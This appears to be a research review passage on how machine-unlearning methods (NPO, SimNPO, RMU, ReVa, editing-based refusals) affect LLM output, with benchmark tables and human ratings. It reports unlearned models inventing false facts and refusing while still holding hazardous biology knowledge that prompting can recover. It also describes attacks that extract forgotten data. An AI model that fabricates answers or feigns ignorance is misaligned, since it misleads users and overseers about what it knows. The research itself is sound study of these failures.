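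The KL term helped in Yao and colleagues' later runs. On ordinary book text, a reward model scored the output of the unlearned Llama-2-7B almost the same as the original's (−4.66 in both cases). But the test text came from the same collection as the text in the KL term, so the result is weak evidence of how the model answers questions close to the forgotten content. Yao and colleagues also warn that if the forget and retain texts differ in format, a model can learn to respond to the format alone. It might then answer any question with nonsense but continue ordinary prose normally.

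*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B removed facts selectively in one test but not in another. After the model unlearned 40 real-world facts, its answers shared no words with the correct ones for either forgotten or retained facts. After it unlearned 20 facts about invented contracts, the word overlap was 0.16 for forgotten facts and 0.69 for retained ones. The model had learned the contracts through recent fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to isolate.

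NPO and SimNPO don't reliably confine the damage to the unlearned material either. Gu and colleagues tested models that had unlearned WMDP's biology text. They counted correct written answers to general-knowledge questions and measured how often replies to commonsense questions followed the instructions.

| Model | MMLU | Correct general answers | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before unlearning | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99.0% |
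| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, before unlearning | 63.8 | 1,720 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 50.6 | 519 | 76.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 55.8 | 39 | 0.8% |

After unlearning with NPO, Zephyr could answer almost no general questions in writing, although its MMLU score was still well above chance. SimNPO had the same effect on Llama, even though it kept a higher MMLU score than NPO did. Which method damaged written answers more depended on the base model, so neither is clearly safer.

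Milder damage can occur in text that looks normal. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), who introduced Partial Model Collapse in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of unlearning that John Doe is a carpenter. The word "carpenter" should become less likely after a question about Doe's job, but not in a text about furniture. They took words from TOFU's forget set that also occur in Wikipedia passages and compared their probabilities after unlearning with those in a retrained model. After NPO, the probabilities were 0.12 lower on average, and many fell from almost 1 to almost 0. After Partial Model Collapse, the average difference was about zero.

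Incoherent output also affects people with legitimate questions. Gu and colleagues, for example, treat facts about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because it raised the risk of heart disease, as knowledge to remove. A pharmacist or a former patient could have good reason to ask about the drug, but the NPO model replied with repeated tokens.

### Gibberish as a trace of what was removed

Zhang and colleagues object to gibberish mainly because it doesn't match what a retrained model would write. This mismatch can reveal which text the developer removed.

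Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers reworded, and picked the answer to which the unlearned model gave the lowest probability. With NPO, this was often the correct answer, especially when that probability was close to zero. Someone with a list of candidate answers and access to the model's probabilities could recover the fact because of the unlearning. Picking the least likely answer gave no such advantage after Partial Model Collapse.

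An outsider who has both the original and unlearned versions of a model can learn more about the unlearned data by comparing them. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that, with GPT-Neo-1.3B, attacks that used the differences between the two identified the unlearned data better than attacks on the original model alone. This is a realistic risk when a company publishes a model's weights and later replaces them.

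Unlearning leaves a stronger trace on the exact text used than on the knowledge behind it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* found that after NPO or SimNPO with retain training, loss had risen further above its original level on the texts used for unlearning than on other texts about related claims. A developer could therefore reveal which documents it tried to unlearn without removing the information in them from the model.

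This objection conflicts with the demand that gibberish stay confined. Better confinement makes the model more useful, but it also makes the forgotten people easier to identify, because the model writes nonsense only about them. A model that has collapsed completely reveals little, as the near-ideal PrivLeak of gradient ascent on MUSE's news articles showed.

*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) instead aims for a model whose confidence doesn't reveal whether it was once trained on a text. In theory, tests based on perplexity or loss should then be unable to distinguish forgotten text from unseen text. To check this, the researchers run a detector on the model before and after unlearning, and on a retrained model for comparison.

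### Fluent inventions

A fluent false answer avoids nonsense but may mislead the user. Yao and colleagues make this criticism of *Who's Harry Potter*, whose unlearned model might describe Harry Potter as an actor, a writer or a director. They think no answer is better than a wrong one. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that an invented substitute misleads the user more than openly admitting uncertainty. In their Vioxx example, the model unlearned with RMU made up a description of the drug.

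False answers could leave a private person worse off than before unlearning. A wrong birthplace may not matter much, but an invented criminal conviction would be defamatory. False answers are also harder to notice than gibberish, and they can spread to people nobody asked the model to forget. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, an NPO model answered a question about the retained author Evelyn Desmet with the novel "The Last Refuge" instead of the correct title, "Crimson Horizon".

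However, a retrained model may invent answers too. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the retrained TOFU model made up a "Golden Booker Prize" for Al-Kuwaiti. TOFU's training data answers every question about its fictional authors with confidence, so a model trained on it is less likely to admit ignorance. *Editing as Unlearning*, by contrast, argues that a model without a given fact should say so, because developers usually train chatbots to respond that way to unfamiliar questions. Both descriptions can be right for different models, so the retrained-model standard doesn't by itself establish whether an unlearned model should invent an answer or admit ignorance.

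### Refusals that hide knowledge

A refusal misleads nobody about the fact itself, but if a model always declines to discuss a person, it remains unclear whether the model still contains the information. Maini and colleagues raised this question when they introduced TOFU.

In several tests, models trained to refuse or to say "I don't know" still had the knowledge they were meant to lose. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about hazardous biology. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%, so the training had removed almost nothing. It refused only 15% of the written questions, and maintained only about a third of those refusals when asked again. Scholten and colleagues found that a model trained to say "I don't know" revealed little when they sampled 100 answers to each question, but much more when they made it continue from the words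 "The answer is:".

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that unusual refusals alone can reveal whom or what a developer made a model forget.

### Measuring honest ignorance

In a May 2026 paper, Gu and colleagues try to define what a good answer would be. They call unlearning honest if the model keeps its abilities and honesty on retained knowledge, forgets the target, and consistently admits that it doesn't know the forgotten content. A response is dishonest if it confidently states the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or drops an earlier refusal when the user rephrases the question or gently presses the model.

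They measured this with 1,200 written questions from WMDP's biology test. They first counted refusals, then asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know. The last column shows the share of all questions on which the model still refused after this follow-up.

| Zephyr-7B model | Refused at first | Refused after follow-up too |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
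| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU removes the knowledge without training the model to report that it is missing. Ordinary refusal training produced many refusals, but after one follow-up the model stopped refusing in most of those cases. NPO and SimNPO produced almost no refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the NPO model refused 0.2% of the questions and the SimNPO model refused none, compared with 5.9% before unlearning.

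ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, starts from a model that has already unlearned the content. They asked this model 20 unanswerable questions, such as the number of neurons in a particular man's brain, and averaged its internal activations just before it replied. Further training pushed the activations on hazardous text towards this average, whereas RMU pushes them towards a random vector. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was 30.6%, not far above chance, and MMLU was 57.6. ReVa depends on another method to remove the knowledge. Without RMU first, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and the model refused only 2.4% of the questions.

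The refusal score's detector counts "unable to answer" and "sorry" as well as "I don't know", so it doesn't separate refusals from admissions of ignorance. The follow-up question asks for a yes or a no, and "yes" counts as consistent, so a model that tends to say yes would score well regardless of whether its answers were consistent. In a longer test with five rounds of rephrased questions, a ReVa model became less consistent as the conversation went on, with its share of refusals falling steadily from 64% to 25%.

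Gu and colleagues also took the NPO model that had chosen "I don't know" on 94% of the multiple-choice questions and replaced that option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. The model chose the new sentence about as often. On Llama-3-8B, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 71.1%. When they shuffled the options on Zephyr, the rates fell to 19.2% and 17.7%. A model that always picks the same letter out of five would choose each of them 20% of the time, so the apparent admissions of ignorance were a preference for one letter.

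### What people thought of the refusals

*Editing as Unlearning* argues for contextual refusals, which mention what the user asked about. It adapts knowledge editing, a group of methods for changing a model's answers to particular questions, by using a refusal as the new answer. The model writes a refusal for each question, and an editing method such as WISE or AlphaEdit then trains it to give that refusal. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, one edited model replied that it had no access to information about the book's author. A model edited with AlphaEdit but without contextual refusals answered "204 years ago".

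Twenty people rated answers from Llama-2-7B from 1 to 5 on how trustworthy each answer was and how well its meaning fitted the question. The last column gives the word overlap with the true answers when the researchers reworded the forgotten questions.

| Method | Trustworthiness | Fit to the question | Overlap on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.55 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 2.56 | 2.38 | 0.62 |
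| WISE, tailored refusals | 2.93 | 3.21 | 0.48 |
| AlphaEdit, tailored refusals | 2.01 | 2.12 | 0.10 |

WISE's refusals got the best ratings, but only about 3 out of 5. Tailoring the refusals raised their rating for fit by 0.39 but lowered their rating for trustworthiness by 0.23. The two methods that raters trusted most also produced the least forgetting. Some raters may have trusted those models because they still gave correct answers, as the DPO model did in the published example when it named Jane Austen. The ratings support contextual refusals as a way to communicate with users, but they are poor evidence of forgetting. They also don't cover NPO, SimNPO or the retrained model.

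### Scoring fluency directly

Several papers score the quality of the output text, but simple statistics are unreliable. Yao and colleagues report diversity, the share of distinct tokens in the output. After unlearning Harry Potter, it was 0.007, or about one distinct token in 140. That low score reveals repetition, but a random list of different words would score 1 despite being incoherent. Perplexity misses repetition because repeated words are easy to predict. Yao and colleagues therefore declare their perplexity-based fluency score meaningless when more than 80% of an output repeats one character.

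Using a language model as a judge can avoid both errors. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o this way for *ReLearn*. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses a judge that checks only for incoherence, so wrong answers, partial answers and refusals all pass. This separates writing quality from successful forgetting. If fluency were the only measure, a model could score well by inventing facts.

Making forget-set answers more readable can also make retain-set answers worse. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compared two ways of disrupting a model's internal representations, one towards a random direction and one towards the direction of a meaningful concept. In a judge model's pairwise comparisons, the concept direction gave more coherent text on the forget set but could lower quality on the retain set, perhaps because retained text uses the same concept.

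### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

After a privacy request, the best reply to a question about the forgotten person is the one the model would generate about someone absent from its training data. If it normally replies that it has no information about such people, giving the same reply doesn't reveal that the person was removed, whereas nonsense or a special refusal would. Evaluators could test this directly by asking the same questions about forgotten people and newly invented ones, then checking whether anyone can tell the replies apart.

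A copyright holder may care mainly about copying, and incoherent output prevents that as well as any other reply that doesn't reproduce the text. But readers also ask about a novel's plot, characters and reviews, and incoherent answers to those questions harm them without helping the author. The author and the company that trained the model may also disagree about whether unlearning should leave traces, because an abnormally high loss on a novel is evidence that the company once trained on it, and the author might want that evidence.

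The case for accepting gibberish as successful unlearning is strongest when the removed knowledge is hazardous. The developer can announce what it removed, so refusals need not reveal a secret, and there is no retrained model to match. But the case holds only if the gibberish doesn't spread to ordinary medicine and biology, and it often did in the NPO and SimNPO models that Gu and colleagues tested.

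Researchers still disagree about the standard for successful unlearning. Zhang and colleagues want a model indistinguishable from the retrained one. Scholten and colleagues doubt that a single retrained model is a sufficient reference, because training the same model twice can produce noticeably different results. They aim only to remove the information from the output, and note that a model may infer a fact it never saw, such as Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace. Their method produces invented answers, gibberish and generic refusals, and they count all three as removal. Gu and colleagues would accept only the refusals, and only if the model no longer had the knowledge and still refused when asked again.
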